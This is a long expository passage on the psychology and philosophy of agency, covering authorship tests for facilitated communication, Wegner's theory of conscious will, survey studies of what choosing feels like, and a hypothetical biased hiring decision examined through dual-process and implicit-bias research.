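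A helper's sincerity doesn't show who is writing, so an authorship test has to give the two people different information. A tester can show a picture of a key to the person who needs help and a picture of a cup to the helper, without letting either see the other's, and ask the pair to type what is in the picture. If they type "key", the answer came from the person who needed help, and if they type "cup", it came from the helper. Gazzaniga and LeDoux's test of P.S. worked on the same principle.

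Tracking the person's eyes is not a substitute. She might look at a letter before touching it because she chose it, or because the helper tilted the board or leaned slightly towards it, and the recording could look the same either way.

In newer methods such as the Rapid Prompting Method and Spelling to Communicate, the helper usually holds up a letterboard instead of holding the person's hand. Schlosser, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate*, looked for studies of these methods that could show who was writing, and found none. They recommend against using the methods until independent studies show that they are valid. The lack of such studies doesn't show that the methods fail, and some people who spell this way may be writing their own words. But if helpers can't tell by feel whose words they are, their confidence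 is not a reason to skip testing.

### Whether the missing feeling excuses anyone

Suppose a helper supports a boy's hand as it types that his father beats him. A court sends the boy to live elsewhere. An authorship test later shows that the helper wrote the message, although she sincerely felt that the boy was typing. Should the father blame her?

She did not lie. She knew she was supporting a hand but not that she was making an accusation, and ignorance of what one is doing can be an excuse. Whether it excuses her depends on whether she had reason to suspect the truth. Her excuse is fairly good if a trainer she trusted had taught her the method and she had never heard of any doubts about it. It is poor if she knew that helpers often write the messages and refused to take a test, even though typing felt exactly the same to her in both cases.

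Now suppose that she takes the test and accepts the result, but the next message still feels as if it comes from the boy. If it contains another accusation and she sends it to the police, she can't defend herself by saying that it didn't feel like hers. Her feeling is the same in all these versions of the story, but how much she is to blame depends on what she knows or should have found out.

The psychologist Stanley Milgram suggested that people who obey an authority come to see the authority, rather than themselves, as the source of what they do. Losing the feeling of authorship isn't enough to excuse them. If it were, following orders would be a defence. Wegner and Wheatley's theory also implies that even a carefully planned act will not feel willed unless the plan comes back to mind just as the person acts. The accountant who decided on Monday to steal might be thinking about lunch when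 she clicks "pay" on Wednesday. She may feel hardly any conscious will, but she has still stolen the money.

The helper could have let go of the boy's hand at any time, so she had control over holding it. She might still say that she had no control over the typing, because she couldn't stop doing something she hadn't noticed. That may be true of her small pushes on his hand.

Sharlow would add that the pushes may not have been actions. He argues that a movement can look like an action without being one, and that Wegner begs the question by counting unwilled movements as actions. Wegner and Wheatley use a looser definition from animal research, on which behaviour is voluntary if instructions or rewards can start or stop it. Sharlow's point works well for spasms but is less convincing for typing. The students in the yes–no experiment pressed the correct key nearly nine times out of ten, so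 their movements depended on what the questions meant. They were using what they knew, even if they did not intend to give their own answers. Cases like this fall somewhere between an ordinary action and a twitch, and it isn't obvious that the feeling of will should decide how to classify them.

### Signals from the muscles

Wegner's theory treats a person's arm almost as if it were the branch in the park. A rival account explains the sense of agency, the feeling that a movement is one's own doing, by how the brain controls movement. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also predicts what the movement should feel and look like. It then compares this prediction with signals from the muscles, joints and eyes. If they match, the movement feels like the person's own, and if they don't, it may feel as though something else is responsible. On this account, a person can feel that a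 movement is her own without having had a conscious thought about it.

Nahmias gives an example that Wegner's three conditions do not account for. Christina, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, lost proprioception, the sense of where one's body is and how it is moving. She learned to get around by watching her limbs. Her intentions came before her movements, matched them and were their only apparent cause, but she no longer had the normal feeling of being the source of what she did, and described herself as disembodied. Apparently the three conditions are not enough to produce the full feeling without signals from the body.

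Wegner and Wheatley cite a study of schizophrenia that fits the prediction account at least as well as their own. In 1989 Frith and Done had patients play a video game and correct their errors without seeing the results. Patients who reported that an outside force controlled them did worse than patients who didn't. Wegner and Wheatley suggest that these patients had no thought to match with the movement. But a player who can't see the results has to detect errors by comparing what she feels with what her brain predicted, and a fault in that comparison would explain both the uncorrected errors and the sense of alien control.

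Nahmias (2002) also doubts that the feeling requires a thought just beforehand. In *When consciousness matters*, he quotes the footballer Tiffany Milbrett on her late equaliser in the 2000 Olympic final: "I had no thoughts. My body just did what it did." He argues that athletes in this state still feel responsible for what they do, because they trained to act without thinking. He thinks Wegner misdescribed the experience in holding that people lose the sense of authorship in skilled actions. If Nahmias is right, the prediction account can easily explain the athletes' feeling, since the brain presumably predicts practised movements best.

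The prediction account also has gaps. People can feel that they are willing themselves to concentrate or to work out a sum, and Wegner and Wheatley point out that muscle signals can't explain that. Muscle signals also can't easily explain why the timing of the word "swan" affected the *I Spy* students' ratings, unless hearing the word led them to push. The two accounts may describe different contributions to the same feeling. In the mirror experiment, participants sent no commands to the hands they were watching and reported little control over them. Hearing a matching instruction raised their ratings by only about a point. The *I Spy* students all had their hands on a moving board, and their ratings were around 45 even when the word came at the wrong time. In both experiments, bodily signals could explain the general level of the ratings, and the thought could explain a modest increase.

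### What "illusion" could mean

In 2002 Wegner published a book called *The Illusion of Conscious Will*. Nahmias distinguishes three things that the title might mean:

- No immaterial soul moves the body. Most psychologists and philosophers already agree, and Wegner's experiments have no bearing on the question.
- No conscious state of any kind affects what people do. Wegner denied that he meant this. He thought that the feeling of will helps people to appreciate and remember what they have done.
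- The conscious thoughts that come just before an action belong to a system that interprets behaviour and has no influence on the system that produces it. Nahmias calls this "modular epiphenomenalism" and thinks it is what Wegner mainly argues for.

The last of these is a claim about how the brain is connected, and it would be startling if true. To establish it, researchers would have to show that the brain processes behind conscious intentions don't contribute to the ones that produce movement. Wegner relied mostly on cases in which only the feeling or only the action occurs. Nahmias replies, much as Levy does, that such cases show only that each can occur without the other.

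Wegner also stressed that people can observe few of the processes behind an action. But Nahmias argues that this makes the experience incomplete rather than illusory. Someone who watches one billiard ball knock another across the table can't see what the balls' molecules are doing, but she is still right that the first ball moved the second. He also separates illusions from mistaken theories. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads on their ends, even after you have measured them. If people believe that an immaterial soul moves their arms, they have a mistaken theory, and they can give it up without any change in how it feels to move.

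Wegner's own statements leave his meaning unclear. The 1999 paper concedes that the real and apparent causes of action probably correspond some of the time, and that the feeling of will can indicate, though not conclusively, that the mind is causing an action. But it ends by calling the belief that conscious thoughts cause actions an error, like believing that a rabbit has really come out of an empty hat. According to Sharlow, Wegner acknowledged in the book that "construction" would have been as good a word as "illusion", and he compared the feeling of will to a compass.

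Critics objected that a list of exceptions doesn't refute a rule. Wegner replied that if the feeling of control were a direct reading of what caused the action, it would never be wrong, so a single failure would show that it is always an inference. He also said that thoughts do cause actions in many ways, and that his theory was only about the feeling.

Read this way, the theory is plausible and much less alarming than the book's title. An inference can be reliable even if it is sometimes wrong. Drivers are right to rely on a fuel gauge, for example, although its reading depends on a float that sometimes sticks. Wegner's cases can't show how often the feeling of will is wrong in normal use, because he and others collected or designed them to show it going wrong.

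The experiments don't even show people being confidently wrong:

| Situation | Who produced the outcome | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared mouse, free stops | Mainly the participant | 56 out of 100 for intention |
| Shared mouse, forced stops | Mainly the confederate | 52 out of 100 for intention |
| Another person's hands in a mirror | The other person | Below 3 on a seven-point scale of control |
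| Cutting the cards, both groups | The participant or the experimenter | 47 out of 100 for control |
| Yes and no keys | The participant | 37% of the influence credited to the confederate |

On average, participants claimed far less than full control over what another person had done, and they still claimed some control over what they had done themselves. These moderate answers were appropriate, because the researchers had made it hard to tell who was responsible.

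Facilitated communication is the serious exception, because helpers can be certain but wrong about who is writing messages on which someone else's life depends. Their situation meets none of Wegner's conditions for feeling that one caused an action. They don't recognise any prior thought of their own as the source of the message, the movement doesn't match anything they meant to do, and another person is present who might be typing.

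The driver at the red light was in a much better position. She was alone in the car, she meant to keep going, and her foot did what she expected. She would be a worse witness if she had meant to brake and hit the accelerator by mistake. The car's movement would not match her intention, so the car would seem to be the cause. She might sincerely insist that it had accelerated on its own, and the officer would learn more from inspecting the pedals than from asking her again.

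## What people say choosing feels like

The driver at the red light also said that she could have stopped. It's hard to see how anyone could check that claim, because no experimenter can put her back at that amber light, with the same van behind her and the same brain, to see whether she ever brakes. She probably believes it because both braking and driving on felt open to her at the time. Philosophers have long tried to describe this feeling, and some have used it as evidence that people's choices are not determined in advance.

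Philosophers disagree about what people feel when they choose. John Searle thinks that anyone who attends carefully to ordinary action will sense that "we could be doing something else right here and now", with all other conditions the same. The libertarian C. A. Campbell could not help believing that it was up to him which of two genuinely open possibilities he took. Timothy O'Connor, another libertarian, says that he seems to produce each decision himself, in view of his reasons, and that the reasons don't seem to cause it. If these descriptions are right, people feel that they have a power nobody could have in a deterministic world, where the same past always leads to the same choice.

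John Stuart Mill looked in himself for the power to have acted otherwise with everything beforehand the same, and did not find it. Whenever he imagined having acted otherwise, he imagined that something had been different beforehand, such as knowing a fact he hadn't known or wanting something more than he had. He thought he could have committed a murder, but only if he had desired it more than it horrified him. Joseph Priestley thought a man can be conscious only that nothing hinders him from taking whichever fruit looks more desirable. People could have the abilities that Mill and Priestley describe even if determinism were true.

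Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2004) point out in *The Phenomenology of Free Will* that philosophers who write about the experience of choosing tend to assume that everyone's experience is like their own. These philosophers also tend to find the experience that supports their theory, which is a good reason to ask people who don't have a theory.

### Students, golfers and flat-hunters

Nahmias and colleagues asked 96 undergraduates who had not yet studied free will to imagine or recall a tough decision after which they thought "I could have chosen otherwise". The students then said what they would mean by that. Sixty-two per cent would mean that they could have chosen otherwise only if something had been different, such as a desire or a consideration that came to mind. Thirty-five per cent would mean that they could have done so even if everything had been exactly the same, and 3 per cent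 chose neither description. The philosopher J. L. Austin said that when he missed a short putt, he could have holed it in conditions precisely as they were. In a survey of 33 people, only 24 per cent understood the thought "I could have made that putt" in Austin's way.

People can answer such questions by thinking about what a sentence means, without recalling how any decision felt. The researchers therefore also asked 12 people to think aloud while choosing between three flats. The participants said things like "Hardwood floors — I like that", and none mentioned a self settling a choice that everything else had left open. This is only weak evidence that they had no such experience. Someone thinking aloud on a walk wouldn't mention that the ground feels solid either, and the researchers suggest that the experience may be too normal to notice.

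Training people to notice what choosing feels like has its own risks. In a 1927 study, the psychologist Honoria Wells and five other trained observers chose between pairs of drinks over hundreds of trials and described each choice. At first their descriptions were mostly passive, for example that a drink seemed to draw them towards it. When they said they were missing something in the choice, they were told to watch for it closely, and they soon began to report "self-activity", a term they knew from the theories they had studied. Wells compared them to beginners with a microscope, who overlook things that are plainly there. But nobody else could inspect what her observers had found, whereas a second person can look down the same microscope.

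### Choosing after a lesson in determinism

Deery, Bedke and Nichols (2013), in *Phenomenal Abilities*, doubted that the students had understood the descriptions they chose between. They also thought that tough decisions were a poor choice of example. Legend has it that Martin Luther, refusing to renounce his writings, said that he could do no other. He may have said it to express his commitment while still feeling that the decision was up to him. The researchers therefore used easy choices, in online experiments that went like this:

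1. Participants considered a choice, such as which of two charities should receive 50 cents. In some groups the choice was real and the researchers paid the money.
2. They rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that it felt as if they could choose either option. Only people who answered 5 or more continued.
3. They read about "causal completeness", the researchers' name for determinism. One example was that if the whole past were replayed, Barack Obama would again have to pick Joe Biden as his running mate. Two true-or-false questions tested their understanding, and anyone who got one wrong received an explanation and a second try.
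4. They rated, again from 1 to 7, a statement about what would follow if causal completeness were true.

| Choice | People | What would follow from determinism | Mean agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a sledge left or right, imagined as happening now | 27 | Something is mistaken about how the decision felt | 4.93 |
| The same, imagined as happening years ago | 45 | Something is mistaken about my saying I could have gone the other way | 5.24 |
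| Two tree charities, imagined | 35 | I couldn't really have chosen differently | 5.60 |
| Two tree charities, real | 37 | I couldn't really have chosen differently | 5.78 |
| Trees or children with cancer, real | 40 | I couldn't really have chosen differently | 5.85 |
| Two buttons, one of which wins 5 cents, real | 41 | I couldn't really have chosen differently | 5.34 |
| The same buttons, for people who agreed that they felt unsure which one wins | 38 | I knew which button wins | 2.66 |

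Every mean differs significantly from 4, the middle of the scale. Deery and colleagues concluded that people experience an ability to do otherwise that is incompatible with determinism, and that they don't confuse it with uncertainty.

The wording makes this less convincing. People who have just learned that Obama *had* to pick Biden may be applying that lesson, rather than reporting how their own choice felt, when they agree that they couldn't have chosen differently. Two reviewers raised a similar worry, and the researchers replied that the sledge experiment used different words and got the same result. But only one group, the 27 people in the top row, rated whether the feeling itself would be mistaken. Their average rating was less than a point above the midpoint, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 4.2 to 5.7.

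*Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?* (Honma, Inarimori and Miyazono 2025) adds three objections. First, thinking about determinism may have changed how people remembered the choice. Second, people could pass the test by luck. Someone who guessed every answer would pass each question within two tries 75 per cent of the time, and both questions 56 per cent of the time, although the explanations would presumably have helped. Third, the last row of the table tests the wrong kind of uncertainty. Some compatibilists think that when people feel they can do either of two things, they are only unsure which one they will do. Participants should therefore have rated a statement about which button they would press, but they rated one about which button would win.

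Misunderstanding determinism probably isn't the whole explanation. In two of the groups, people who needed correcting saw less conflict with determinism than people who were right the first time (4.82 against 5.96, and 4.25 against 5.60, though the second difference narrowly missed significance). Honma and his co-authors cite a 2023 study in which about 95 per cent of people who had passed a comprehension test still agreed with at least one of four statements that confused determinism with fatalism. That figure is weaker evidence of confusion than it seems, because someone who answered by tossing a coin would agree with at least one of the four statements 94 per cent of the time.

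### Differences between people and the influence of theory

Honma and colleagues see four general problems with using the experience of deliberation to work out what free will is. The experience may differ between people, theory may influence it, reports of it may be unreliable, and it may not be relevant.

People seem to differ in what choosing feels like. Nahmias's students split roughly two to one. Deery and his co-authors asked 214 people whether both options felt open. Nineteen did not agree that they did, and the researchers left them out of the later questions. Seven of the 19 were among the 50 people choosing whether to give money to trees or to children with cancer. Perhaps giving it to the trees did not feel open to those seven, but the numbers are too small to show that. If experiences vary this much, they can't support a theory about what everyone must feel when choosing.

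If a libertarian feels undetermined partly because she believes she is, citing the feeling as evidence for the belief is circular. Honma and his co-authors therefore suggest relying on laypeople, because philosophical theories are less likely to have shaped their experience. But teaching participants about determinism makes them less like laypeople, and without that lesson they may not understand the question.

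Most people may not be able to report reliably whether a choice feels undetermined or merely open, just as they can tell coffee from apple juice but can't describe the flavour in detail as a professional taster can.

### Horgan on the limits of introspection

The philosopher Terry Horgan thinks that introspection reveals a good deal about acting. In *The Phenomenology of Agency and Freedom* (Horgan, 2011), he asks what it is like to raise your hand and close it into a fist. He answers that you experience yourself as the source of the movement. It doesn't feel as if you have a wish and your hand then happens to move, or as if the wish makes your hand move in the way that fear might make you shudder. You also experience it as up to you whether to move, which Horgan calls "core optionality". He thinks that even someone handing a wallet to an armed robber feels this, since she could refuse, however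 stupid that would be.

Horgan therefore accepts much of how libertarians describe the experience, and thinks that anyone can confirm it by introspection. But he denies that introspection can establish whether determinism would make the experience inaccurate. *The Experience of Free Agency* (Deery and Nahmias, 2023) sets out the distinction behind this, which is between not experiencing an action as determined by earlier states and experiencing it as *not* determined by them. A black-and-white photograph of a car doesn't show it as red, but it doesn't show it as some other colour either. Similarly, if the driver noticed nothing that made her keep going, it doesn't follow that she noticed that nothing did.

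Horgan also explains why people still judge that their experience conflicts with determinism. He thinks that ordinary judgements of freedom are about things like threats and addictions, and that merely asking whether freedom is compatible with determinism raises the standard for calling something free. Similarly, someone might call a table flat until a physicist asks whether it is *really* flat. On this view, Deery's experiment raised the standard by which its participants judged their experience.

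*Is Agentive Freedom a Secondary Quality?* (Horgan and Timmons, 2022) argues that the experience of acting probably leaves open whether determinism is true. The paper compares this experience with seeing colour. Anyone looking at a tomato can tell that the red seems to be on its surface, but it isn't obvious in the same way that actions seem undetermined. People can tell that acting doesn't feel like watching one billiard ball knock another, and they may then conclude that it feels uncaused. But plenty of causal processes are nothing like colliding balls, including the nerve signals that move a hand. Horgan and Timmons also claim that nobody can imagine two experiences of acting, one that leaves open whether the action has prior causes and one that rules them out, and say how they would feel different.

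That claim seems right, but it is better evidence for the limits of introspection than for compatibilism. If nobody could tell the two experiences apart, nobody can tell by introspection that theirs is the compatibilist one. Horgan and Timmons accept this and argue that their explanation is the better one. For example, people clearly benefit from being able to feel the difference between moving and being moved, but feeling undetermined has no obvious further benefit.

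Better ways of collecting reports might not help much either. Horgan and Timmons (2011), in *Introspection and the phenomenology of free will*, consider several, including thinking aloud and combining introspection with other evidence. If Horgan is right, even a person who paid perfect attention to her choice and described it as she made it would not have the answer.

Oisín Deery, who led the survey experiments, has since proposed a different explanation. When the driver compares braking with driving on, she imagines what each would lead to and ignores whatever might cause her to pick one. If someone asks her about determinism, she has to think of the same choice as the result of earlier causes. The two ways of thinking seem to conflict, but both can be correct, like views of a building from close up and far away. For Deery, the suggestion of openness is part of the experience itself, whereas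 Horgan thinks people add it when they interpret the experience.

### Whether acting feels like anything in particular

Some philosophers doubt that there is a distinctive experience of acting. Daniel Dennett wrote that people witness their decisions arriving but don't witness them being made. Another sceptical view is that what people call experiences of agency are beliefs they form about themselves to make sense of their behaviour. If so, the driver's sense that she could have stopped is much like her explanation about the van, and it could be wrong for the same reasons.

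Bayne argues that there is a distinctive experience of acting, and in a 2011 chapter he argued that it is a form of perception. On this view, the experience represents things as being a certain way, as seeing does, and it can be wrong. This would explain how the experience could survive a change of belief, as the Müller-Lyer illusion does. A driver who became convinced of determinism would presumably still feel, at an amber light, that she could brake or drive on.

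Searle disagrees. He thinks the experience of acting is the intention itself, which is more like an order than a report in that it can fail but can't be false. If he is right, the experience can't be an illusion, but it can't be accurate either, which undermines his own appeal to it as a sign of freedom. William James's patient, who thought he had raised an arm that someone was holding down, seems to fit Bayne's view better. But Searle could say that the patient's intention failed and that he separately formed a false belief about his arm.

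Even if Bayne is right, the experience may not represent anything as complicated as freedom from determinism. Some philosophers think that people see only colours and shapes and then judge that the thing in front of them is an apple. Similarly, people might feel only that they are doing something and then judge that they are doing it freely. In that case, Campbell and Mill were both describing their opinions.

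### What it would take for the feeling to be an illusion

An experience is an illusion only if things are not as it represents them, so nobody can say whether the driver's feeling was an illusion without first saying what it was a feeling of. There are several candidates:

| What she felt | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| Nothing is stopping me from braking | The pedal is jammed |
| I'll brake if I decide to | Her leg would freeze whatever she decided |
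| I haven't yet settled what to do | She has already decided without being aware of it |
| I am the one doing this | A spasm is moving her foot |
| I could do either, with everything up to now exactly the same | Determinism is true |

Determinism threatens only the last of these. Libet's results, as he interpreted them, would threaten the third, but only for the roughly 0.3 seconds between the unconscious decision and a person's awareness of it. Whether the feeling of will is an illusion, as Wegner claimed, also depends on what people feel. If they feel only that nothing is stopping them and that they are the ones acting, they are usually right.

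Even the most ambitious feeling of freedom might be accurate in a looser sense. Deery compares it with seeing colour. Tomatoes may not have the simple, intrinsic redness they seem to have, but people still distinguish seeing a red tomato from hallucinating one, because tomatoes do have some property that normally causes the experience. Similarly, whatever normally goes on when people feel free might be close enough to the freedom they seem to have. This suggestion makes it easier for the experience to be accurate, but it still needs an account of how close the match must be.

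O'Connor wants to use the ambitious feeling as evidence that people are undetermined. Like Bayne, he would trust such experiences until there is strong reason not to, and he adds that doubting this one would lead to doubts about perception in general. However, the driver would not normally seem to see the tomato if it were not there, and scientists can explain how her eyes detect it, but nobody has explained how she could detect that her choice had no sufficient cause. If her feelings depend on what her brain is doing, she would feel exactly the same in a deterministic world where her brain went through the same states. Deery and colleagues think people do have the ambitious feeling, but even they are not inclined to treat it as evidence against determinism.

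If people feel undetermined but are not, they are under an illusion for much of their waking lives. Deery and Nahmias think that whether this is so matters more in some ways than the dispute about responsibility, since most philosophers agree that people can be responsible in several senses even if determinism is true. Philosophers disagree mainly about whether anyone deserves blame or punishment as retribution.

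The feeling may also be a poor guide to when people are free. Campbell and another libertarian, Peter van Inwagen, think that people exercise free will only in hard cases, such as a conflict between duty and desire. Dennett thinks this consequence proves that van Inwagen's argument is wrong, because people exercise free will every day. People also don't report feeling freer in hard cases. Wells's observers felt less in control when two drinks were about equally attractive. In surveys from the 1980s by the psychologist Malcolm Westcott, people rated freedom lowest for choices between two important options that seemed equal.

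Responsibility doesn't closely match the feeling of control. Horgan thinks that a compulsive hand-washer on his third wash in ten minutes still feels that he could refrain, yet his control is doubtful. The accountant who steals with her mind on lunch has plenty of control but hardly feels it. To find out whether the driver could have stopped, in the sense that matters for a fine, the officer can test her brakes and measure how far she was from the line when the light changed.

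## A biased hiring decision and who answers for it

Helen recruits warehouse managers for a delivery company and has two finalists. Daniel has nine years' experience and a diploma, while Imran has five years' experience and a master's degree in logistics. By the company's usual standards, they are equally good. Helen recommends Daniel, and when her manager asks why, she says that experience matters most in this job. She believes this, but Imran's ethnicity tipped her decision. If the two men had swapped CVs, she would have recommended Daniel for his master's degree.

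Helen knows what she did and that she did it, but she is wrong about why, as the stocking shoppers were. Unlike their choices, hers lost someone a job. Whether she is to blame depends partly on facts about her mind that she can't report, and philosophers disagree about which of those facts matter.

### Criteria that follow the candidate

Suppose the company scores experience and training from 0 to 1 and normally gives them equal weight. Helen can give Daniel the higher score by changing the weights only slightly.

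| | Experience | Training | Total with equal weights | Total with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Imran | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

If the men had swapped CVs, she could have got the same totals by giving training the weight of 0.6.

In *Confabulation*, Bortolotti imagines a similar case in which she recommends Tim over Arya for a research job. She says she chose him because he is more confident and has more relevant experience, but Arya is his equal in both. A colleague could refute that explanation by reading the CVs. Nobody can refute Helen's explanation that way, because Daniel does have more experience, and experience is a legitimate reason to prefer a candidate.

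Her bias would show only over many decisions. Suppose she chooses between 20 equally matched pairs, each with one candidate from her own ethnic group, and in 17 of them she gives more weight to whatever that candidate is better at. If ethnicity had no effect on her weights, she would do this in 17 or more pairs about one time in 780. Even then, nobody could say which of the 17 decisions ethnicity had changed.

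In 2005 the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen reported experiments in which people seemed to do what Helen does. Participants considered applicants for police chief, who were either men or women and either streetwise or formally educated. Participants favoured men, and they changed their view of what a police chief needs to match whichever qualifications the man had. They did not describe the men as tougher or better educated than women with the same CV. In a further experiment, participants committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex, and the discrimination disappeared. This is good evidence that the shifting criteria helped produce the biased choice and did not merely excuse it.

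The participants who shifted their criteria most readily in favour of men also thought themselves more objective. In 2007 Uhlmann and Cohen found that getting people to think of themselves as objective made them rely more on sexist beliefs. In *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (2004), Norton, Vandello and Darley found a similar pattern in six studies covering jobs and college places, and both gender and race. Participants inflated the value of their preferred candidate's qualifications, whether they were favouring their own group or another one.

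### The same experiments fifteen years later

Uhlmann later helped repeat his own work with a much larger sample in *Creative destruction in science* (Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, 2020), which combined materials from the 2005 and 2007 experiments. The original effects did not replicate. Men favoured the female candidate for police chief by 0.128 of a standard deviation, and women favoured the male candidate by 0.018, which is close to zero. Before seeing the results, 184 of 194 scientists had predicted that men would discriminate against the woman.

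Overall, the applicant's sex no longer affected the hiring criteria, but people who saw themselves as highly objective chose criteria that favoured the woman. If they did so without noticing, they were as wrong about their reasons as Helen is. However, they may have noticed, since participants who had taken part in similar studies were more likely to favour the woman, and Tierney and colleagues think the men may have been trying not to look sexist. Someone who rates a candidate higher to look fair, and then cites her communication skills, isn't confabulating.

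In a field audit, researchers send employers matched applications under different names and count the replies. The employers don't know they are in an experiment, so they have no reason to impress the experimenter. *On the trajectory of discrimination* (2023) combined 85 audits of gender discrimination, with 361,645 applications over 44 years. The preference for men in male-dominated and mixed occupations had disappeared by 2009 and has, if anything, slightly reversed since. Discrimination against men who apply for stereotypically female jobs has not changed. For race, a 2017 meta-analysis of field audits by Lincoln Quillian and colleagues found persistent discrimination against Black applicants, so Helen's choice is not far-fetched. But counting replies can't show what the recruiters believed about their own reasons.

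There is some further support for the advice to settle the criteria first. Tierney and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Charles Ebersole on beliefs about child care, in which participants read about studies that compared home care with day care by different methods. Participants tended to reject a study's method if its results contradicted their beliefs, unless they had said beforehand which method was more valid. An earlier experiment had suggested that parents in this position believe what they want to be true. In the larger sample, prior beliefs shaped participants' judgement, but wishes did not. If recruiters are similar, Helen may have marked Imran down because she expected less of him, rather than because she wanted him to fail. That difference will affect how much some philosophers blame her.

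### A fast verdict and a slow defence

Dual-process accounts explain how Helen could reach a verdict for one reason and sincerely give another. On these accounts, fast processes start automatically when triggered. They use little working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once, so several can run together. People are usually aware of the result, such as a feeling that Daniel would fit in, but not of the steps behind it. Slow processes need working memory, run one at a time, take effort and work less well when a person is tired or busy. They also let people reason about things they don't believe, as Helen does if she imagines Imran in charge of the night shift.

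Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich think that fast processes supply a default answer, which people can then accept, correct or defend through slow thinking. Steven Sloman proposed that both kinds of process work on a problem at the same time and sometimes conflict. On the first view especially, a person could end up using slow thinking to defend a verdict reached without it.

Evans and Peter Wason found an early example in the 1970s, in a puzzle with no moral content. Participants see four cards showing D, K, 3 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to say which cards to turn over to test a rule.

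- Rule: if there is a D on one side, there is a 3 on the other. Only a D paired with some other number would break it, so the right cards are D and 7. Most people choose D and 3, or just D.
- Rule: if there is a D on one side, there is *not* a 3 on the other. Only a D paired with a 3 would break it, so the right cards are D and 3, and most people choose them.

People seem to just pick the cards that the rule mentions, which happens to be correct for the rule with "not" in it. But when explaining their choices for that rule, they often said they were trying to prove it false, which is the right idea. With the other rule, the same people said they were trying to prove it true. If they had chosen their first answer because they understood the problem, they should still have understood it a few minutes later. In a follow-up experiment, Evans and Wason told different groups that different answers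 were correct, including wrong ones. People readily explained why the answer they had been given was right, and felt confident about it.

Helen's slow thinking may have had a similar task. If it started from the question "What makes Daniel better?", it could produce a true answer, his nine years' experience, without Helen ever considering whether he is better.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks most moral judgement works like this. In a 2001 article he argued that people reach moral verdicts by quick intuition and then reason to justify them. He thought people seldom reason themselves out of a verdict in private, but often influence one another's intuitions by talking. His best-known evidence is the story of the siblings' harmless incest, in which people went on condemning the act after they had run out of reasons, an effect he called moral dumbfounding. Jefferson (2018), in *Confabulation,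 Rationalisation and Morality*, points out that these people may have had an accurate explanation, "it just feels wrong", but didn't consider it good enough.

Critics doubt that the participants had run out of reasons. Edward Royzman and colleagues found in 2015 that many people don't believe the story's claim that the sex did no harm and could not have done any. Someone who doubts this has a reason to condemn the sex, even if the interviewer won't accept that reason. The philosopher Peter Railton compares the siblings to two people who play Russian roulette and survive. They did no harm, but playing was still a terrible idea, and a person who says so is not making up an excuse for a feeling of disgust. Cillian McHugh and colleagues did find dumbfounded people in later experiments, but the number depended a good deal on what they counted as dumbfounding. Haidt's story therefore gives weaker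 support than the card puzzle to the claim that reasons usually come afterwards.

In 2018, David Melnikoff and John Bargh criticized the two-way division itself, arguing that its supporters conflate four features of a mental process: whether it is conscious, intentional, effortless and controllable. If a process can have or lack each feature, there are 16 possible combinations, but the division leads people to expect only two. Skilled typing fits neither, since the typist intends every word but hardly has to think about her fingers. Evans and Stanovich had already answered a similar objection by making the demand on working memory the defining difference and treating speed and most of the rest as typical but not essential. This saves the theory, but then calling a process "fast" or "type 1" doesn't settle whether Helen was conscious of it or could have controlled it.

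A quick verdict can be as good as a slow one. Wim De Neys and colleagues have found that people who solve reasoning problems correctly often have the right answer immediately and use the extra time to justify it. A recruiter with 20 years' experience may recognise a good warehouse manager before she can say why. In *Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience*, edited by Feltz, Missal and Sims (2020), the philosopher Markus Schlosser separates several kinds of control and guidance. He concludes that the traditional picture of intentional action is compatible with dual-system theory, with some qualifications about the role of consciousness.

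### How well people know their own biases

Implicit bias here means being influenced by someone's social group in how one treats them, without being aware of the influence. Psychologists have mostly studied it indirectly, with the Implicit Association Test. In one round, people press the same key for white faces and pleasant words, and in another they press the same key for Black faces and pleasant words. Someone who is faster in the first round gets a score that indicates an automatic preference for white people.

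In 2014 Adam Hahn and colleagues asked people to predict their results on five such tests, each about a different pair of social groups. The predictions were quite good, although many researchers had assumed that the test detects attitudes people don't know they have. *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, by Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, combined 17 exact replications from Canada, the United States and Germany, and participants predicted the pattern of their results in all 17. The average correlation between each person's predictions and scores was 0.56 after a statistical correction (0.61 in laboratories and 0.37 online). Hahn or a close collaborator ran all of these studies, so a replication by an unconnected group would be useful.

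According to Goedderz and colleagues, the participants' predictions seemed to reflect insight into their own minds, beyond what they knew about most people's results. This is more evidence for privileged access, like the renters' advantage over their observers.

If Helen is like these participants, she could probably have said on Friday morning that she reacts less warmly to some ethnic groups than to others. But she could know that and still not know that the reaction had changed how much weight she gave to experience. The replications tested whether people know about the reaction, but the explanation she gave her manager concerns its effect. The correlation also measures only whether people get the order of their five scores right. A person could order them perfectly and still think all her biases are much milder than they are.

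Test scores are also a poor guide to what people do. A 2019 meta-analysis by Benedek Kurdi and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.10 between people's scores and their behaviour towards the groups in question, which means that scores account for about 1 per cent of the differences in behaviour. In the same year, Patrick Forscher and colleagues found that changing people's scores did not produce corresponding changes in their behaviour. An employment tribunal could therefore learn very little from Helen's score about why Imran lost the job.

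### Blame for a reason she didn't know about

In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), Neil Levy argues that people are responsible for an action only if they are aware of the facts that give it its moral significance. This information has to be available to guide what they do, even if they aren't actively thinking about it. Levy thinks that only such information can be checked against the rest of a person's beliefs and values. If Helen had been aware that ethnicity was tipping her choice, her belief in equal treatment might have stopped her. She wasn't aware of it, so on Levy's view she isn't directly to blame for discriminating.

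Evidence that she noticed the influence would reverse that verdict. The replications of Hahn's work don't provide it, because they concern whether people are aware of an attitude, not whether they notice it affecting a decision. They may still support holding her indirectly responsible. If she knew that she tended to react this way and had been told to set her criteria in advance, she can be blamed for not doing so.

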